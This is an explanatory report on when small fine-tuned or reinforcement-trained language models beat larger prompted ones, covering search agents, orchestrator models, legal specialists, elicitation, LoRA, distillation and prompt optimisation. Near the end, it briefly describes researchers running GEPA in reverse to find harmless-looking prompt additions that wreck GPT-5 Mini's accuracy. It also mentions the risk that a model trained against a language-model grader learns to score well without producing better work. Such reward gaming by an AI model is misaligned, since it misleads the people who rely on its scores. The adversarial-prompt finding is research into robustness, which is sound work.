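| Xbench-DeepSearch | 78.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 |
| GAIA, text questions | 71.3 | 76.4 | 71.2 |
| Seal-0 | 41.8 | 51.4 | 53.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 22.0 | 35.2 | 24.5 |
| BrowseComp | 27.5 | 54.9 | 19.6 |
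| BrowseComp, Chinese | 32.5 | 65.0 | 40.8 |

The small model effectively tied with GPT-5 on Xbench and lost on the other five tests, scoring half as much as GPT-5 on the two BrowseComp tests. BrowseComp questions can require reading more than 20 pages, which often filled the model's context window. Against Sonnet 4.5, it won clearly on two tests, tied on GAIA and lost on three. These results are impressive for its size, but they don't show that it generally beats GPT-5-class models.

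The model first learned from examples produced by Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter search model. After this it scored 55.6 per cent on GAIA. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 71.3 per cent, about the same as Tongyi DeepResearch's 70.9.

Other small search models have gained less. In *DeepResearch-9K* (2026), a trained 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 22.5 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 20.18 per cent for DeepSeek V3, a much larger but older model. None of the trained models scored far above 20 per cent. *CAFE* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents. Worked examples and GRPO raised its score from 4.4 to 6.8 per cent, and the paper's own method reached 7.7. The training used easier searches, so part of the problem may be that skill at short searches doesn't carry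 over to long ones.

### Small models that direct larger ones

A small model can also hand the hardest steps to a larger one. Su and colleagues trained Orchestrator, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to decide at each step whether to search the web, run code or consult another model, such as GPT-5. Only attempts that solved the task earned a reward, and the reward was higher for attempts that cost less, finished sooner and used the tools the user preferred.

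They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions), FRAMES (questions that require combining facts) and τ²-Bench (simulated customer service). In the table, "basic tools" means search, code and functions such as looking up a flight. The costs are averages for the first two tests.

| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 cents |
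| Untrained Qwen3-8B, basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator-8B, basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5, basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents |

Orchestrator beat GPT-5 by two to three points on each test, at less than a third of the cost. But most of its improvement on Humanity's Last Exam came from being able to consult stronger models, which alone raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's score by 25.9 points. Training added another 6.5. The savings are easier to credit to training, which cut the cost by two-thirds.

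GPT-5 did worse when it could consult other models, because it sent most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Orchestrator's win over GPT-5 on τ²-Bench is also doubtful. OpenAI reported 84.2 for GPT-5, which is higher than Orchestrator's score, but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7.

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar 7-billion-parameter model trained by Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. The model writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it selects a model, writes that model's instructions and specifies which earlier answers that model can see. The available models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Training used only 960 problems.

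Conductor averaged 77.27 per cent across seven tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, compared with 74.78 for GPT-5, the best single model. Choosing the best single model for each test would have averaged about 75.8, so planning and combining answers added about 1.5 points to that.

Orchestrator and Conductor show that a small model can learn to manage larger ones well. They still depend on frontier models for much of the difficult work, so they do not show that a small model can replace them.

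### Tenet and other very large specialists

Harvey, which makes software for law firms, has applied the same kind of training to legal work. Its *Tenet Research Preview* describes Tenet, a model trained to read a client's files and produce documents such as memos and marked-up contracts. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, August 2026) reports Harvey's announcement that Tenet outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

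But Tenet is not a small model. Harvey built it from Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, 280 times the 10-billion limit for a small model. Tenet is therefore evidence that specialised training can improve even a very large model, but not evidence for using a small one.

Harvey's main test is its own Legal Agent Benchmark, which counts a task as complete only if the work meets every criterion, with an average of about 50 criteria per task. Fireworks AI, Harvey's training partner, reports that Tenet completed 19.7 per cent of the 120 held-out tasks (about 24), compared with 10.8 per cent (about 13) for Kimi K3. Tenet came second overall. It came first on a related 50-task test of contract work, but its two-point lead over Kimi K3 was equivalent to one task.

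Training also explains only part of Tenet's improvement on APEX Agents, a test from another company that Harvey did not use in training. Tenet scored 74.0 per cent, compared with a published 58.8 for Kimi K3. But Harvey ran Tenet with its own supporting software, and found that this software alone raised Kimi K3 to 67.5, so less than half of the 15-point gain came from training.

Frontier models have advanced since August. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an outside ranking dated 19 November that uses Harvey's benchmark, puts Gemini 4 Argon first at 27.08 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra at 16.25. It doesn't include Tenet, and its scores can't be compared with Tenet's earlier ones because the test has changed. Tenet's base model, Kimi K3, scored 12.92 per cent untuned, well above Claude Fable 5.2's 5.00, so some of Tenet's reported lead over Fable 5 may have come from the base model.

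The ranking also shows how small errors spoil long tasks. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 per cent of individual criteria but completed only about a quarter of the tasks.

Thomson Reuters took a similar approach with two Qwen models, of 397 billion and 35 billion parameters. Chen, Parker and colleagues report in *Thomson* that the larger model averaged 78.5 per cent across 24 tests of legal, tax and general work, up from 73.0 before training and close to Claude Opus 4.8's 79.5. About a third of the gain came from one test of political neutrality, where its score rose from 51.5 to 97.3. Its score on Harvey's benchmark rose from 70.6 to 85.7. The smaller model gained less, averaging 74.6, up from 71.7, and remained about five points behind Opus.

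The closest Harvey has come to a small model is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen that learned the contents of one simulated law firm's files. Harvey reports that the model found relevant past cases about as well as frontier models, at a tenth of the cost per query. Knowledge of a single firm's files is narrow and rarely changes, much like the labelling tasks on which small models do best.

### What the training needs

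Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. If a model succeeds on 1 per cent of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has only a 7.7 per cent chance of containing a success, so more than nine groups in ten give it nothing to learn from. At a success rate of 25 per cent, about 90 per cent of groups contain both successes and failures. Qu and colleagues therefore tested the model eight times on each question before training and kept only the questions it got right between one and seven times. When progress stalled, they repeated the selection with harder questions, and GAIA accuracy rose from 64.7 to 68.3 per cent.

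Worked examples can give a weak model its first successes. Zhou and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model already succeeded often enough to improve by reinforcement learning without them, from 20.5 to 35.7 per cent. Examples alone raised its score to 36.2 per cent, and examples followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 41.5 per cent. Nielsen and colleagues instead let Conductor call on strong models from the start, so even its early plans often produced correct answers.

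The model also needs somewhere safe and cheap to practise. Qu and colleagues trained LiteResearcher with 73.2 million searches and page visits, which would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 on commercial services. They instead built a local copy of 32 million web pages, which also responded at least ten times faster. They deleted the page each question came from, so the model had to find the answer elsewhere. Su and colleagues had a language model invent databases, tools and customer requests, then checked whether each attempt at a request left the database in the correct state.

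Finally, reinforcement learning needs a way to grade each attempt. A program can compare two databases, but it can't easily judge a legal memo. Harvey used another language model to check each document against criteria written for the task, which risks training a model to score well without producing better documents. The training used about 1,750 simulated cases and ran for two months on 150 high-end processors, which is far beyond the resources of most organisations.

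The furniture shop could manage something much smaller, with a copy of its order system and some invented customers. A program could check every refund against the order and the guarantee. A person or another model would still have to judge whether the letter to the customer was tactful.

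## Why training can stand in for size

A model with 0.8 billion parameters has far less room for knowledge and skill than GPT-5.4, so its better scores on Preply's grammar task need explaining. Training may have brought out an ability the small model already had, which researchers call elicitation. The task may be so narrow that a small change to the model is enough. Or the small model may have learned the ability from the larger model that wrote its training examples. All three explanations can be true of the same model, but they predict different failures.

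### Elicitation and the LIMA experiment

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, the original training to predict text. Later training only teaches it which format to use with people. For example, a base model that responds to a question with three more questions may still have learned the answer.

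"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time, and as that of an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback 65 per cent of the time. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

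Those percentages include ties, and they measure preference, which style can influence. For *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics. On new GSM8K problems, the first copy got 14.7 per cent right and the second 46.5 per cent. GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred the first copy's answers 84.4 per cent of the time and the second's 0.24 per cent.

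They also sorted the models' mistakes by type. About 100 examples were enough to fix most errors of format, but errors of reasoning kept falling as the training set grew to thousands. Accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

P ∝ D^(1/b).

Accuracy grows in proportion to the number of training examples raised to the power 1/b, so each doubling of the examples multiplies accuracy by 2^(1/b). If b were 4, that factor would be about 1.19, and a model at 40 per cent would reach about 48 per cent after one doubling. Accuracy kept rising after format errors had levelled off, which suggests that post-training taught more than a format.

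Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were using "capability" in different senses. They propose measuring how much information it takes to get a model to a given score:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ.

The program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a LoRA add-on, in compressed form. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs and reported the shortest they found.

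The base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. A 151-kilobyte program reached 78.4 per cent, and much longer ones scored hardly any higher. Most of the ability must already have been in the base model, since 545 bytes is too little to store the arithmetic skills the test requires.

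In the same study, however, the smaller SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. At two bytes per parameter, that is roughly the size of the model. A little information gets a good base model most of the way to its best score, but the last few points may take much more.

Elicitation explains why a small model does better after tuning. It doesn't by itself explain why the tuned model beats a larger one, which presumably has the same abilities and more. Elicitation can explain this only if the larger model is also performing below its potential. GPT-3 was in 2022, when it often failed to attempt the task, and so were the frontier models whose prompts left out the annotators' conventions.

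### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning is a harder case, because the model practises instead of copying examples. Researchers test whether it adds abilities by giving the model many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success is

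1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will usually fail the first time, but it has a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the chance per attempt to 40 per cent makes the model far more useful, even though it could already solve the problem given enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the researchers found correct reasoning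 in at least one attempt at 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that one base model solved.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover with the newer Qwen3-14B. Training raised first-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

Training can change a model's behaviour only slightly. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained the base version of Qwen3-4B with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then generated answers with the untrained model, substituting the trained model's first-choice token only where the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4 per cent of positions.

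| What wrote the answer | Correct on one attempt, % |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Base model, with the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

One opening word recovered about a third of the gain, and the substitutions recovered 90.5 per cent. This supports the idea that training elicits abilities the base model already has, because the base model wrote 96 per cent of the tokens in the improved answers. But each substitution also affected everything that followed, and the answers became nearly twice as long. Simple rules, such as inserting "Wait" to make the model reconsider, did not reproduce the benefit. The model had learned from its training which choice to make at particular points.

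Some experiments do show new abilities, mostly built from old ones. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. On some combinations it had not seen in training, such as a moving box with gravity, the share of its programs that passed every test rose from almost zero to between 60 and 70 per cent. It still scored close to zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined into one, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model got 69.4 per cent right, compared with 40.3 per cent when trained on the original single problems.

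*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile these findings. In its experiments, reinforcement learning produced new composite skills only when the model already had the component skills. A model that can look up an order and check a guarantee may learn to do both in the right sequence, but a model that can't read the guarantee lacks one of the skills it needs to combine. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points to a related obstacle, which is that models have no successful attempts to learn from on the problems that most need a new approach.

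The distinction matters less in practice than in theory. A customer usually sees one answer, so doubling first-attempt accuracy is useful even if the base model could have found the same answers in 256 attempts.

### Separating the two stages of training

Tuned models of different sizes differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning, which makes it hard to tell what size contributes to each. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, found a way to mix the two stages. For every possible next token, their method, called emulated fine-tuning, calculates

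log p(emulated) = log p(large base) + log p(small tuned) − log p(small base) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting one small model from the other leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Adding that change to the large base model approximates what the large model would do after the same fine-tuning, without anyone having to train it.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A large base model has learned that he was born in Paris, but may complete the sentence with the year instead. A small tuned model has learned to answer with a place, but not which one. The probabilities below are invented. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the change made by fine-tuning appears as a ratio.

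| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Small tuned ÷ small base | Emulated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 60% | 50% | 2% | 0.04 | 3% |
| Paris | 35% | 25% | 48% | 1.92 | 84% |
| Another city | 5% | 25% | 50% | 2.00 | 13% |

On its own, the small tuned model would rank the wrong city slightly above the right one. Its fine-tuning still helps by steering the answer toward a city, and the large model supplies the knowledge of which city is correct.

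The tests applied the method to three model families, with small versions of 7 billion parameters and large ones of up to 180 billion. GPT-4 rated the answers to 512 prompts. Scaling up only the pretraining mainly improved factual accuracy, and produced nearly 70 per cent of the gain from using a fully tuned large model. Scaling up only the fine-tuning mainly improved helpfulness, which GPT-4 judged by estimating how satisfied a critical user would be.

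The ratings are somewhat noisy. GPT-4 and human annotators checked 100 answers for factual errors and agreed only 61 per cent of the time. The researchers re-examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77 per cent of them. The models were general chat assistants from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for narrow tasks or newer models.

The overall finding fits the earlier results for the smallest InstructGPT model and the ChatGPT imitators, which people liked despite their weaker accuracy. It also suggests why small tuned models do well at annotation and sorting. The learner's sentence or the customer's complaint is already in the prompt, so the model needs few facts of its own.

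### A small change for a narrow task

Fine-tuning can succeed while changing very little of a model, and LoRA depends on this. Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are grids of parameters that turn one list of numbers into another. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original matrix W fixed and learn an update that is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The layer's output for an input x becomes

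h = Wx + BAx.

For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 and an update of rank 16, A has 16 rows and 1,024 columns, and B has 1,024 rows and 16 columns:

trained parameters = (16 × 1,024) + (1,024 × 16) = 32,768

parameters in W = 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576.

The update therefore trains one parameter for every 32 in the original matrix, or 3.1 per cent. This proportion shrinks as models get wider, and at GPT-3's width of 12,288 the same rank would give 0.26 per cent. A reduces the 1,024 input numbers to 16, and B expands them again, so the update can respond to only 16 independent patterns in the input. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model's exact behaviour.

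Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a model to a task requires only a low-rank change, and their results support this. On eight standard language tests, the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa averaged 86.4 with every parameter trained and 87.2 with a LoRA update of 0.3 million parameters. For GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports later research from Thinking Machines Lab in which well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about two-thirds of the computation.

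A rough calculation for the furniture shop shows why such a small update might be enough. Choosing one of five categories conveys at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The 5,000 labels therefore add at most about 11,600 bits, or roughly 1.5 kilobytes, to the information in the complaints. The 32,768 numbers in the LoRA update above, stored at 16 bits each, take up 64 kilobytes. Even an update to a single matrix therefore has ample room for the shop's decisions, provided the base model can already interpret the complaints.

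The size of the update needed also depends on the base model and the prompt. Celikik and colleagues used a rank of 16 for their 4-billion-parameter model, which kept the long prompt, but 128 for the 0.8-billion one, which had a short prompt and had to learn many of the rules through training. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a rank-128 update trains a quarter as many parameters as the matrix contains. A very small model with a short prompt can therefore need a fairly large update, even for a narrow task.

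A narrow task also helps because the model doesn't have to stay good at anything else. A general model uses the same parameters for French poetry, tax law and Python, and training that improves one may weaken another. Developers of a general assistant have to prevent or repair that loss, as OpenAI did by mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's training. The shop only needs its model to sort complaints, so training can use any capacity that helps to separate complaints about delivery from complaints about damage, even if the model gets worse at other tasks.

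To test whether a specialist model also needs more background knowledge, Christou and Tsoumakas gave one model extra pretraining on literary text before tuning it to find relations in fiction. The extra pretraining made no practically meaningful difference to its accuracy, so at least in that one case, the useful training came from the labelled examples.

### Learning from a larger model

Many small models have had help in training that their parameter counts don't reflect. In distillation, a small student model is trained on the outputs of a teacher model. These can include the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers, which gives the student more to learn from than a label alone. If the shop's teacher model writes "arrived late, but the scratch makes it damage", the training example includes the detail that decided the case.

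*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) used such explanations to train T5 models, an older Google family. In its best-known result, a T5 with 770 million parameters beat a few-shot prompted PaLM with 540 billion. On one reasoning task where the researchers had only unlabelled examples, a model 45 times smaller than PaLM still beat it after training on half of those examples. PaLM is long out of date, so this result now matters mainly as an early demonstration of the method.

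Yue and colleagues tested more directly whether distillation adds ability. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of problems the base model could eventually solve, but distillation widened it, and the distilled model stayed ahead however many attempts each model had. The distilled model had learned ways of solving problems that the base model rarely or never produced.

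*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the general argument that supervised fine-tuning can do more than elicit existing abilities, because good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have found by itself. Reinforcement learning, meanwhile, may only amplify existing behaviour if it keeps the model close to its starting point.

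In longer tasks, a teacher's examples, like recordings of experienced staff, rarely show how to recover from a mistake. Distillation on the student's own outputs, as in the newer form of context distillation, addresses this by training the student to match the teacher's token probabilities at each step it took.

It does require a teacher whose probabilities the trainer can read, which usually means an open-weight model. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes that fixed examples also keep a model from exploring strategies the teacher didn't use. Many recent projects, including LiteResearcher, therefore start with a teacher's examples and continue with reinforcement learning.

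### Students that exceed their teachers

A student model can become better than the model that wrote its training examples. Preply's small model outperformed GPT-5.4, and in the tool-selection study at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, an 8-billion-parameter student outscored its 402-billion-parameter teacher after training on the teacher's worked examples alone. This is possible because the student learns to match the examples it receives, which can be better than the teacher's usual work.

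Filtering is the easiest way to improve a teacher's labels. Suppose a teacher labels 10,000 complaints and gets 80 per cent right. A checker removes three-quarters of the wrong labels and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the right ones. That leaves 7,600 right labels and 500 wrong ones, so 93.8 per cent of the labels the student trains on are correct.

Correcting the teacher's examples improves them further. During training, the teacher can use help that would be too slow or expensive for everyday use, such as a second look at its own answer or the output of another program. Preply had GPT-5.4 review its earlier annotations alongside another program's output. Without the improved data, the student model would have done worse than GPT-5.4.

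Errors can also average out. Suppose that the teacher must decide whether each complaint concerns damage, and makes random mistakes 20 per cent of the time. Among 25 nearly identical complaints, about 20 will have the right label. The chance that most of the 25 labels are wrong is

the sum, for j from 13 to 25, of C(25, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(25−j) ≈ 0.0004,

where C(25, j) is the number of ways to choose j complaints out of 25. A student that learns the usual label for complaints of this kind will therefore almost always be right, although the teacher was wrong one time in five. But averaging removes only random errors. If the teacher always treats late, scratched wardrobes as delivery complaints, all 25 labels will be wrong in the same way, and the student will learn the mistake.

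GPT-5.4 reviewed or wrote nearly all the training examples for the small model that beat it, so the result also depended on the computation used to train GPT-5.4. The small model's own training cost doesn't include that computation. Preply could save money by using GPT-5.4 once and then running the cheaper small model, but it could not have used this method without a large model. This dependence is common. The smallest InstructGPT model learned from a larger reward model, and some small base models, such as Microsoft's Phi series, train partly on synthetic text.

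Other small models have won without learning the task from a larger one. Walmart trained its RoBERTa model on human-labelled answers, and Christou and Tsoumakas's tuned models beat GPT-5.4 on a human-labelled dataset about people's lives. Learning from a larger model is therefore an important part of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it.

### Failures these explanations predict

If fine-tuning only brings out what a model learned in pretraining, it should fail to teach new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this with 100 news events that postdated Llama 3 8B's pretraining data. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They supplied the new facts, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt, to both the base model and a version already trained to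 answer other two-step questions.

| Two-step questions answered correctly, % | No new facts supplied | Fine-tuned on the new facts | Relevant fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Model trained on other two-step questions | 27 | 55 | 71 |

The direct questions were part of the fine-tuning data, so the two-step questions are the fairer test. Fine-tuning did teach some new facts, which is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. But it did so unreliably, and the better-trained model did best when the fact was in its prompt. Even after training, the models sometimes invented details of the events. The shop should therefore put this week's delivery dates in the prompt and use fine-tuning to teach the model how to use them.

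The small-change explanation predicts problems when a job grows. A model fine-tuned to sort complaints may have lost other abilities that the shop later needs, and a low-rank update that captured one set of rules may not have the capacity for twenty.

A small model that learns an ability from a teacher model should fail where the teacher consistently fails, because neither filtering nor averaging will catch a mistake that looks normal. It should also be weaker on cases missing from the teacher's examples. Preply anticipated this by asking GPT-5.4 for extra sentences with rare grammar, but developers can't request examples of a problem they haven't thought of, such as the first complaint about a garden shed.

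## Where the larger prompted model wins

Many of the small models' wins depended partly on the conditions of the comparison. The large model had a minimal prompt, was a generation or two old, or hadn't been given the conventions it was expected to follow. The task was also narrow and stable, with enough volume to justify the cost of training. When one of these conditions doesn't hold, the larger prompted model may win.

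### Better prompts

People usually improve a prompt by reading a model's mistakes and rewriting the instructions. In *Tau² Benchmark*, Hejman (2025) reports that rewording the policies given to GPT-5-mini raised its success rate in simulated customer service by more than 20 per cent.

Automatic prompt optimisation hands this work to software. Suppose a system has prompts Π and parameters Θ, and a program gives its output on an input x the score μ(x; Π, Θ). Fine-tuning changes Θ. Prompt optimisation leaves Θ alone and looks for

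Π* = the prompts with the highest average μ(x; Π, Θ) on new inputs,

within a fixed budget of rollouts. A rollout is one attempt at a task, including the scoring.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced one of the best-known methods. Applied to the furniture shop's sorting prompt, it would work as follows:

1. The software divides the sorted complaints into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the original prompt on the selection set.
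2. It picks a prompt from its pool, which at first holds only the original, and runs the model on a few complaints from the feedback set.
3. A scoring program returns a number for each answer and, where possible, a written reason, such as "wrong: the wardrobe was scratched, so this is damage".
4. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts and the reasons, and rewrites the instructions.
5. If the new prompt scores higher on the same few complaints, the software tests it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.
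6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out, and the shop gets the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

Always rewriting the current best prompt tends to get stuck, so in step 2 GEPA sometimes picks a different one. Suppose the selection set has four complaints. Prompt A gets complaints 1, 2 and 3 right, prompt B gets 3 and 4, and prompt C gets only 3. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every complaint and better on two. A is among the best on three complaints and B on two, so GEPA picks A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. B has a lower average, but it may contain a rule that A lacks. On four tests, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt.

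The optimised prompts read like advice from an experienced colleague. One began as a single line asking for a search query based on a question and a summary of earlier search results. The optimised version included an instruction to name the wider region in the query if the question is about that region but the summary covers a small parish.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on six tests using the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. HotpotQA and HoVer require facts from several documents, IFBench tests instruction-following, and PUPA tests whether a model can consult another model without revealing private details. The other two test mathematics. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each test.

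| Test | Simple prompt, no training | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

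GRPO learns from one number per attempt, whereas GEPA can also use a written explanation of what went wrong. The explanation helps most when the model could do the task if it knew what the task required. GRPO did better than GEPA only on AIME, competition problems where the difficulty probably lies in the mathematics. GRPO made the model slightly worse on IFBench.

The experiment didn't include supervised training on labelled examples, which produced the small models' clearest wins, so these results don't show that prompting beats every kind of fine-tuning. They do show how much a simple prompt can understate a model's ability. On the same six tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini averaged 53.03 with a simple prompt, below the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with GEPA's prompts, and 65.22 with optimised prompts. A researcher who optimised only the Qwen3 prompts would have reported a win for the smaller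 model (assuming GPT-4.1 mini is larger, since OpenAI doesn't publish its size). *Teach Your Agents What You Know (Part 2)* (kevins981, 2025) reports a similar result on an airline customer service test, where GPT-5 mini with optimised instructions beat GPT-5.2 with the standard ones.

A good prompt can also remain useful after a switch to another model, whereas a LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained on. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 62.03 with the prompts optimised for Qwen3, so most of the benefit carried over.

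But prompts can be fragile. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut its accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model began ending its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. Operators can change a rule by editing one sentence, but they still have to test the edited prompt.

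### Adapting the prompt to the model

Researchers often give every model the same prompt, as Airbnb did for most of its classifier comparison. This can make the comparison unfair, because the same wording can cause different failures in different models. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes an experiment, published on 4 December, that adapted the instructions to each model on a banking benchmark. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success on held-out tasks at three budget settings, and the main result was frontier-level performance for 7 per cent of the usual running cost.

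This is evidence for careful prompting more than for size, because cheaper models did much of the work. The cost figure leaves out developers' time. A team that spends $1,000 a month on a frontier model would save $930, which might not pay for a second day of a developer's work. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A bank can check whether a transfer reached the right account, but would find it harder to check whether an explanation of a declined loan was clear.

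Another banking study, *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), gave agents 97 customer service tasks and about 700 policy documents to search. After each failure, the agent saw the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for that situation, which agents could look up in later attempts. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent without any change to its parameters.

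However, the agents attempted the same 97 tasks four times, so a rule written after the first attempt could help with the same task on the second. The gain shows that an agent can use a correction, but it doesn't show that the agent can handle a new request. Tablan and colleagues also work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. Still, customers do repeat each other's requests, and written rules avoid some of the work of retraining, including another evaluation after every update. Rules written by one model could also help another. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, gained 22.4 points from rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had written.

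Training and prompting can also work together. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) at Google Research use reinforcement learning to train a small model that writes prompts for a larger one, whose parameters stay fixed. This could suit teams that want to use a closed model they can't tune, and more teams will be in that position once OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service.

### A moving opponent

A specialist model has to beat the general models available when it is finished, and then the ones that follow.

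Medicine provided an early example. Google built Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical material. It scored 86.5 per cent on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while GPT-4 with five worked examples scored 81.4. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, then raised GPT-4's score to 90.2 using a method called Medprompt, with no further training:

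1. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning for each question in the training set. The software kept only the questions where it reached the correct answer.
2. For each test question, the software found the five most similar training questions and put them in the prompt with their reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answered five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer counted.

The written reasoning added 3.4 points, and the examples and the repeated answers added about 2.2 each. GPT-4 with Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2 on eight of the study's nine medical tests, one of them by only 0.2 points, and tied on the ninth. The researchers had set aside a fifth of the questions until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those, so they had not simply fitted the prompt to the test. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice exams are a poor guide to medical practice.

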